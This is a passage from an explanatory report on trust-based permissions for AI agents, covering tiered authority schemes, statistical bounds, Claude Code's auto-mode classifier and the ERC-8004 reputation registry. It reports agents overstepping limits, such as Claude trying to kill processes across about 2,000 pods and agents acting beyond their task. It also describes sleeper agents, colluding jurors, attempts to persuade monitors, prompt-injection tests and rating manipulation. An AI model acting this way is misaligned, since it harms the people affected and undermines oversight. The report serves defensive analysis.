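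AWS reports no measurements, so its post shows how a company could build tiers but not whether they reduce harm. The weights may also count accuracy for too little. If the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 8 of its last 50 tasks wrong but has perfect marks for everything else scores 96, enough for full access. One that gets every task wrong scores 75 and can stay in T3. In practice, such an agent would probably lose marks elsewhere too, but accuracy needs a separate minimum, just as safety does.

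Each promotion relies on evidence from easier work. An agent in T1 can only read and list, so its record contains no writes when it first gets permission to write. Human approval of high-risk actions in T2 reduces the danger, but only if the system correctly identifies which writes are high-risk.

### Sudden and gradual declines

The reason to promote slowly and demote quickly is that the two mistakes have different costs. An agent with too much authority can do harm immediately, while one with too little usually just causes delay. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this kind in a simulation with six levels of authority. They calculated each agent's readiness as:

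readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

An agent rises one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the next threshold. It falls as soon as readiness drops by more than 0.10 between two readings. The researchers compared this with a symmetric rule that requires three readings to move an agent up or down. The table shows how long agents held more authority than their readiness justified, out of 20 intervals in which their condition was poor or worsening.

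| How the decline happened | Fast demotion after a sharp drop | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

Fast demotion worked very well for a sudden decline but was worse than the symmetric rule for every gradual one. The rule responds only to the size of a single drop, so readiness can fall a long way in small steps without the agent losing any authority. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to low readiness itself, but they didn't test it.

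The AWS design has such a trigger because it compares the score with a floor, but the score changes slowly because it is an average over 50 actions. If an agent with a perfect score suddenly got everything wrong, but lost marks only for accuracy, it would stay in T4 until its 19th mistake. At the speed of Malhotra's cleanup agent, that would take about nine seconds. The safety minimum might catch the problem sooner, but a budget or rate limit would limit the damage in the meantime more dependably.

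Rules like these can also treat agents in the same condition differently. Shihab and colleagues constructed pairs of histories that ended with the same trust, stability and risk. At all 50 end points they tried, the two histories led to levels three apart. Some difference may be reasonable, because a longer history is extra evidence. But an agent could keep its higher level just because it had once qualified for it, while a newcomer in the same condition couldn't get it.

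All of these results come from simulated scores, with no real agents and no actual permissions attached to the six levels. The study is good evidence of how the rules respond to a decline, but it can't show whether they prevent losses.

### Trust that fades with disuse

An agent that did well six months ago and has been idle since may face different tasks and tools when it returns. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes trust scores that fall while an agent is idle. Like Schrock's proposal for spending tokens, it is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and it includes no test results.

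Sato scores agents from 0 to 1 on five questions:

- Does the agent's stated confidence match its results?
- Does it ask for help at the right moments?
- Does it finish its tasks?
- Does it avoid decisions that it later has to reverse?
- Does it adapt when the system refuses a request?

A new agent starts at 0.5 on each. When an agent stops working, its scores move back towards 0.5, with half-lives of 30 to 60 days. The draft doesn't fix an exact formula, but *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a standard one, with a half-life of 30 days:

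score now = 0.5 + (last score − 0.5) × 0.5^(idle days / half-life)

With Sato's 45-day half-life for asking for help, a score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days.

An agent's authority doesn't automatically fall with its score. In Sato's invented example, a booking agent reaches a combined score of 0.87 after 30 sessions, and a person raises its authority from level 2 to level 3. After 45 idle days the combined score has fallen to 0.71, but the agent keeps level 3 because no score has crossed the threshold for recommending a reduction. Idleness can never take a score below 0.5, so it can't lead to a demotion on its own if the threshold is 0.5 or lower.

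A person must approve every promotion, and the agent needs at least 20 sessions, no declining score and no serious incident in the past 30 days. Surprisingly, operators may automate only the least urgent demotions, while more urgent ones always wait for a person. AWS's immediate demotion makes more sense for an agent that could be doing harm in the meantime, because a person can easily restore permissions that the system removed by mistake.

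Some of Sato's scoring rules could also penalise a careful agent. If it urgently asks for help and nobody answers, it gets one of the worst marks for judgement. If a person approves its request within 30 seconds, it loses marks for asking about something trivial, though a careless reviewer might approve an important request just as quickly. The rules for bad scores also conflict. One forbids any score from rising without new evidence, but another moves scores below 0.5 back up towards that value, so an agent could improve a bad record by doing nothing.

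### What 200 clean sessions show

A Beta distribution is a common way to turn a record into an estimate. It describes how plausible each possible success rate is after a given number of successes and failures. Suppose that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, the average of the distribution is:

estimated reliability = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

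A new agent's estimate is 1/2. After 200 clean sessions it is 201/202, or about 99.5%.

This is a sensible best guess, but a permission decision also depends on how unreliable the agent could still be. If an agent fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, applied earlier to 1,000 clean refunds, is the value of p that reduces this chance to 5%:

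(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 200 sessions without a failure, the bound is 1.5%. An agent with a 1.5% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record. Medical researchers use the same rule of three for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

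| Clean trials in a row | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

Sato's minimum is 20 sessions, and AWS's window is 50 actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a working permission gate for agents that, by default, lets some types of action run unattended after only ten clean approvals. The paper argues that this default is 3 to 15 times too permissive.

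Getting the bound below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or 300 days at 100 tasks a day. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 tasks. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure, and an agent ten times as reliable has a 74% chance. For the $1 million wire discussed earlier, 200 clean sessions leave an expected loss of up to $15,000, and 30,000 reduce that limit to $100. Few companies will collect enough evidence to justify unattended work where one mistake could be ruinous.

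*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* uses the lower end of a standard 95% range, instead of the average, for high-stakes decisions. That lower end is 72% after ten successes out of ten and 98.1% after 200 out of 200, so a short record doesn't look as good as a long one.

A short window has a similar limitation. If AWS's score covers only the last 50 actions, it can't support a bound below 5.8%, even after years of perfect work. A longer window would allow a tighter bound, but the score would respond more slowly if the agent got worse. A company could avoid this trade-off by using the full record for promotions and a short window for demotions.

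### When the bound no longer applies

The 3/n bound assumes that somebody noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. For agents, the count often comes from human corrections. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) point out that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

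The trials must also be independent. Two hundred refunds for the same faulty kettle may provide little more evidence than a few different cases. *Physical AI* (2026) warns of the same problem in robotics, where trials can share a setup or an operator.

Even a perfectly observed, independent record applies only to similar work. Weber and Taneja tested an agent that gave professional advice, using another language model to rate its answers. On questions about a new topic, the agent's average rating fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but its rating for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. The test was a small company pilot with 40 to 60 questions per condition.

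An agent's track record may no longer apply after its model or prompt changes, even if its name and login stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. A test of last month's model still accurately describes that model, but it may not justify giving its replacement the same permissions. Shajari's system therefore doesn't assume that the agent keeps its authority after such a change. It can also reduce authority when only the agent's surroundings change, for example when a trading agent tested in calm markets encounters a crash.

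When a system lowers an agent's limits, the change should also apply to actions the agent has already queued. Shajari handles this by giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. Suppose an agent queues a trade under version 41, and the system then lowers its trading limit, creating version 42. The gateway refuses the trade until the system approves it again. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading, and the tests checked that the software followed its rules but didn't measure whether it reduced losses.

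AWS runs a set of tests after every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. However, its design has no rule that sends an updated agent back to probation. Resetting every record after every update would be safer, but agents updated monthly might never leave the lower tiers. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, suggests replaying past tasks and demoting an agent if a new model does worse. This is a reasonable compromise for common mistakes, but a replay of 200 tasks would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

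Attackers cause a different problem because they can choose when failures happen. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that if checks end once a system has passed, no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until then. Continued monitoring can limit the harm if it can also revoke permission. A record of small transactions is equally weak evidence about an agent that would behave differently with more to gain.

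### Should trust attach to the agent, the model or the skill?

AWS keeps one score for each agent. A sales agent could therefore earn a high tier by sorting enquiries and then use it to negotiate contracts. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a "trust gradient" that gives each skill its own level:

1. **Shadow.** The agent drafts actions but never carries them out.
2. **Assist.** A person approves each draft.
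3. **Autonomous-sampled.** The agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample.
4. **Full.** The agent acts freely, with an audit afterwards.

The sales agent could have full autonomy for sorting enquiries while its contract negotiations stayed in shadow. Only a person can raise a level, but software can lower one after a serious decline. The shadow level addresses the weakness of AWS's probation, because the agent practises the task it will later perform. Larsen and Moghaddam present this as a position to debate, report no measurements, and leave open how results should affect an agent's level.

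Keeping a separate trust level for each skill requires more evidence. An agent with 200 clean sessions split equally among ten skills has 20 in each, which raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 1.5% overall to 13.9% per skill. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* still never transfers trust between fields, so an agent with an excellent coding record starts at 0.5 in medicine.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, June 2026) examined how much skill-specific records help when choosing between agents. It used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The best agent for phone tasks was different from the best for payments or music. Using the best overall agent for everything gave an average score of 0.743, and choosing the best agent for each skill raised it to 0.784. This small gain is probably an overestimate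 because the researchers chose and scored the agents on the same results.

Xia and Wang also tested a compromise in which an agent's record on one skill counts a little towards related skills. In a simulation with one trial per skill, this reduced the shortfall from always choosing the best agent from 0.176 to 0.107. But it also made the system easy to exploit. Suppose evidence from a related skill has a weight of 0.1, and an agent has one success at note-taking and no phone tasks at all. Its estimated ability with phone tasks is:

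(0.1 × 1 success) / (0.1 × 1 trial) = 1

The weight cancels out, so a single success at note-taking gives the agent a perfect estimated score for phone tasks. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld records, the system gave it the phone tasks even though it couldn't do them. Limiting the note-taking evidence an agent could collect didn't help, because one success was enough.

Ignoring related skills until the agent had attempted at least one phone task stopped this attack. An attacker could get around the rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but then needed 64 successes at note-taking to be chosen. After two failures, even 64 weren't enough. This suggests evidence from related skills can help decide which agent to try, but a permission should require evidence from the skill itself. The record should also identify the model version and prompt, since a skill learned by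 one version may not carry over to the next.

Some actions may never be suitable for promotion. Larsen and Moghaddam keep legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions under human control at every level. The gate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and action type, and 13 of its 33 action types can never run unattended. In a test, Claude Sonnet 5 installed 53 software add-ons whose instructions included such an action. It attempted one with 23 of the add-ons, and the gate stopped it every time. That result supports permanent limits but provides no evidence about the tiers, because no agent in the test earned a promotion.

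### DynaTrust and the weight of a failure

An ordinary Beta score gives successes and failures equal weight. Many schemes instead make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of agents in which one may be a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

A small language model first screens each message between agents. Clearly harmless messages pass, and doubtful ones go to a jury of other agents with relevant expertise. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and its stated confidence. The result then changes the sender's score:

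safe message: a′ = a + w

unsafe message: b′ = b + w × Ψ

trust = a / (a + b)

The weight w is larger for more critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty much larger than 1. When an agent's trust falls below 0.3, DynaTrust disconnects it and creates a replacement with the same role but without its memory.

Suppose Ψ is 10 and w is 1 (both invented values), and an agent that started from a uniform prior has completed 200 clean sessions. One unsafe message reduces its trust from 99.5% to 94.8%, and it then needs 2,010 safe messages to return to 99.5%. But because of its long clean record, the agent could send 46 unsafe messages in a row before the 47th took its trust below 0.3.

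*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) reduces the cushion by multiplying a and b by a number slightly below 1 before each update, so that old results gradually lose weight. With a multiplier of 0.95, the fifth unsafe message would be enough. AgentCap has no such cushion, because each anomaly cuts the agent's score by 30%, however long the agent has behaved well. If failures have extra weight, though, the score no longer estimates reliability. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75 if failures count triple.

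Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks mixed with occasional harmful requests, using four agent frameworks and five language models. They compared it with a strict policy that isolates an agent after a single failed check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Normal tasks completed | Normal tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
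| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence, blocked 48.7% on average. These percentages exclude attacks that the language model refused by itself. When Li and colleagues removed the trust history but kept the screening and the jury, the system blocked about 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 6.6% of normal tasks. The history therefore improved both rates, but most of the protection came from checking individual messages.

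This is the best measured result among these scoring schemes, but it concerns messages between agents, not permission to move money or delete data. The harmful requests came from a standard set of openly dangerous prompts, which are probably easier to recognise than a refund sent to the wrong account. The jury also has to be mostly honest, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that colluding agents could vote for one another.

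In a longer trial, a team ran for 100 turns with 20 attacks. The sleeper agent's trust fell after attacks on turns 7 and 34, then partly recovered while it behaved normally. DynaTrust didn't remove it until turn 69, when its trust reached 0.226. The replacement had a trust score of about 0.95 almost immediately. That score is reasonable if the fault was in the old agent's memory, which the replacement doesn't inherit, but not if it was in the model, because the replacement would then have the same fault.

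## Approval by people and by a classifier in Claude Code

Most of the tier schemes above exist only as designs or simulations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is in daily use on people's own computers. It handles permissions one action at a time and keeps no score of the agent's past behavior. Until August 2026, a new session by default asked the user to approve nearly every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk). A second AI model, called the classifier, now makes most of those decisions.

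Anthropic introduced this arrangement, called auto mode, as a trial in late March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) notes that a software update had made it the general default by late September.

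### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes six settings, which users can switch between.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | read files in the project folder and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | also edit files and run common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | explore and write a plan, with edits blocked until the user approves it |
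| Auto | whatever the classifier allows |
| Don't ask | only actions approved in advance, with everything else refused |
| Bypass permissions | nearly everything, with no review |

Users can also write rules for particular commands, and a rule that denies a command applies in every mode. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only for isolated machines where the agent can't damage anything important.

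### What the classifier reviews

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed sequence:

1. If the user has written a rule for the action, that rule usually settles it. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually need no review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, network requests, changes to files outside the project and the start of any sub-agent.

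Edits inside the project skip review because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. In effect, auto mode reserves its checks for actions with a higher residual loss.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (except simple lookups) and a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that planted text could mislead it. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected prompt injection.

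Hiding this material can keep the classifier from seeing where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. AgentCap's check on the source of a value is designed for such cases.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running downloaded code, sending sensitive data outside, changing a live system and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks changes to a shared computing cluster that would affect other users' jobs, like the deletions by Malhotra's cleanup agent. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped a similar accident inside the company. Claude had tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

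The user can authorise some blocked actions but must be specific. For example, permission to "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, must name the branch. A prohibition such as "don't push" blocks actions that the classifier would otherwise allow. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose a prohibition when software condenses a long session. Fei and colleagues found the same weakness in generated policies. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

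### When refusals return control to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users can't change these limits.

Under the March design, a run ended if it reached either limit when nobody was available to approve actions. Now the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. This is more convenient for overnight jobs, but it removes a stop that would have made somebody look at why the agent kept getting blocked.

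Sending an action to a person for approval helps only if the person judges it well. In Yan's study of people without a software background, an automated reviewer correctly sent one group all seven actions that went beyond the assigned task, and the group approved them 46% of the time.

### What an approval shows

Approval fatigue means that people who get many requests stop examining them. Anthropic suspects that Claude Code's users have it because they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

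The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), an attentive user who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Plans also give people more to disagree with, such as the choice of method, whereas a prompt often concerns one small step in a plan they have already accepted.

Other evidence makes inattention more plausible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and among the rest (67%), a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for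 six of the seven types of action.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because of deadlines. A tool that treats every past approval as a sign of trust would therefore wrongly count approvals that users gave out of fatigue.

The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

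### Autonomy granted with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

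That interpretation is reasonable, but some of the change may have other causes. At the time, Claude Code asked for every approval by default, so people may have needed a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who disliked the agent's work may have quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group.

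More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection from harm, either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So most interruptions probably do more to improve the work than to prevent accidents. They can also come too late if an agent works as fast as Malhotra's did.

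### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

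The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Letting either the testers or the classifier veto a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught just 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, well below their overall rate. People who click through prompts therefore add little protection against the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the commands it misses are also harder for people to recognise.

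Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of this decline could be a selection effect, because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. Old habits or uninformative prompts may matter more.

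People did much better in Yan's study, where participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They made only 18 decisions, seven of them about unrequested actions, and each came with a plain description of the data, recipient or amount involved. These were everyday actions such as buying travel insurance, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the higher rate suggests that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

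The testers also had little at stake, because the files weren't their own. A developer protecting a real customer database might look more closely, although the survey answers from people in safety-critical work give little reason to expect this. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and benefits when customers let agents work for longer. An independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be much stronger evidence.

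Even so, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier only 116. At those rates, auto mode would lose its advantage only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. Such an increase is conceivable because the classifier lets agents do more unattended work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. But longer runs don't necessarily contain more dangerous commands per task.

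The study also used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be subtler. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions while trying to be helpful, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the current rate may differ.

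The same test shows how Anthropic balanced safety against interruptions. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 17% | 0.4% |

The second step removes most of the needless blocks but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Because most actions are harmless, even a 0.4% error rate can produce more needless blocks than correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would result in 83 correct blocks, 17 misses and about 400 needless blocks. The agent usually only has to retry after a needless block, so many companies would probably prefer the stricter setting for work on a live database.

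### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

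Unlike those in the tester study, these sessions had real consequences, but users had chosen the mode themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more can go wrong in them. The sample also includes only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

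Two outside groups tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across the shared attacks and a separate hidden set fell from 12% to 7%. On the hidden set, which is the better test, the new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed.

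Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. The effect of automatic review is clearer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

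In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that still passed and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is also the argument for capabilities.

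### Judging an action and judging an agent

The classifier checks whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Users who turn off the prompts are instead judging whether the agent has generally worked well for them. Most of their experience is with harmless tasks, and the agent's clean record on those is weak evidence of how it will handle a rare, destructive one.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that this personal judgement matters more than the kind of work. They asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, from writing documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. If people set permissions mainly by risk, differences between activities should explain much more, although each activity can include both safe and dangerous actions. Developers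 who granted more autonomy also tended to examine approval requests less closely.

Judging each action avoids this problem but leaves out useful information. Auto mode doesn't become stricter with an agent that caused trouble in earlier sessions, because it counts blocked actions only in the current session. Unlike a risk budget, it also doesn't limit total potential losses.

The exemption for edits also leaves a gap when an agent does more than the user asked but stays inside the permitted workspace. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents doing this. Version control can reverse most of that damage, but only if someone notices it.

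For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. This is a simple form of risk-based permission, in which the classifier handles routine work and a person makes the decision when a mistake could do serious damage. It should also leave people with fewer prompts to read. The testers' 17% success rate early in a session suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't be enough, and that the remaining prompts also need to explain what the command would do.

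## ERC-8004, a public reputation register for agents

People who use Claude Code can base their trust in the agent on work they have seen it do. An agent that deals with other companies often has no such experience of them. Suppose the company that buys from Harrow Paper gets a cheaper offer from an unknown supplier, whose sales agent requests payment in advance. The company's purchasing agent has no record of this seller, but other buyers might. If they published their experiences, the purchasing agent could use them to decide whether to pay and how much to risk on a first order.

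ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing such records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain and no single party can edit. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025 so that agents could find and deal with unfamiliar agents from other organisations. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner. The number links to a registration file, which should describe the agent and list the services it offers. An owner can transfer the number to somebody else, and the ratings stay attached to the number.

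The reputation registry stores ratings from an agent's clients. The validation registry records independent checks of the agent's work. A validator might repeat the job after putting up a stake that it loses if it cheats, or it might supply a cryptographic proof that the right program ran.

De Rossi and colleagues wanted checks to get stronger as the value at risk rises, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. A buyer might accept good ratings for a small order and insist on validation for a large one. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no working validation registry on any of the three busiest blockchains that use the standard, so the standard offers buyers there only ratings, even for large orders.

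### How a client writes a rating

A client sends a rating from a wallet, which is an account on the blockchain that anyone can create. The rating contains the agent's number, a value and up to two tags naming what the value measures. The client can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. A client can withdraw a rating but can't delete it, and anyone can reply to it.

Quicknode, a company that provides access to blockchains, displays a June 2026 rating that gave 81 for "accuracy" to an agent for detecting networks of fake accounts. According to the file attached to the rating, the reviewer read the agent's registration and description and checked that it responded. The file has no record of the reviewer giving the agent any accounts to examine, so the score is weak evidence of how accurately it detects fake ones.

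Early drafts of ERC-8004 restricted ratings more than the deployed version does. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a job had to authorise the client to rate it. A later draft, on Ethereum's site, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Xiong and colleagues found neither restriction in the deployed version. Any wallet can rate any agent that it doesn't own or operate, and the value can be any number up to 10^38, positive or negative. The wider range lets clients record measurements such as response times and revenue. Removing the authorisation rule stops sellers from blocking likely critics, but it also lets people rate agents they have never used.

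### Moving an average with one entry

Suppose the paper supplier has four ratings that average 95, for a total of 380. A rival adds a fifth rating of −280, which lowers the total to 100 and the average to 20.

The value an attacker needs is:

entry = (n + 1) × target average − n × current average

Here n is the number of existing ratings. If the supplier had 99 ratings averaging 95, the rival would need an entry of −7,405. That is as easy to send as −280, so a long record gives no protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

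Honest entries can distort an average too. Xiong and colleagues found 764 ratings above 100 on one blockchain, 730 of them tagged as revenue. Averaging those revenue figures with ordinary ratings would mix dollar amounts with scores out of 100.

Ignoring values above 100 only changes the method of attack. The attacker then needs several perfect ratings:

ratings needed = n × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

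An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. But most agents have so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one rating of 100 to reach that average.

Using the median instead of the average would stop a single extreme entry from distorting the score, because an attacker would have to supply more than half of all the ratings. But at the lowest fee in the study, $0.0027 per rating, outnumbering even 1,552 honest ratings would cost about $4.20.

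The standard includes a warning against averaging all ratings, and its summary function requires readers to name the reviewers whose ratings they want to count. The documentation for *erc8004 0.4.0*, a programming library for the registries, repeats the warning. Naming reviewers works for a buyer who already knows some reliable ones, but any other buyer has to decide which unknown reviewers to trust, which is the same problem as deciding whether to trust the seller.

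### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the register's launch on each blockchain until 13 May 2026. The register launched on BNB Smart Chain and Base about four days after it launched on Ethereum, and both have lower fees than Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
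| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that wrote ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the roughly 173,000 registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% don't link to a file. A single description of a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. The services in the second row are those the files declared, so the share of agents that actually work could be lower, although the abstract describes the services as live.

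*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations, all made within eight hours. Only 72 had a file that Liu could retrieve and read. One wallet had written 65.8% of their ratings.

Registrations have continued to grow. The analytics firm ASPERN counts 941,317, though it covers more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did. It could read a description for 22% of these registrations, and 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted replied.

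### Ratings without proof of a transaction

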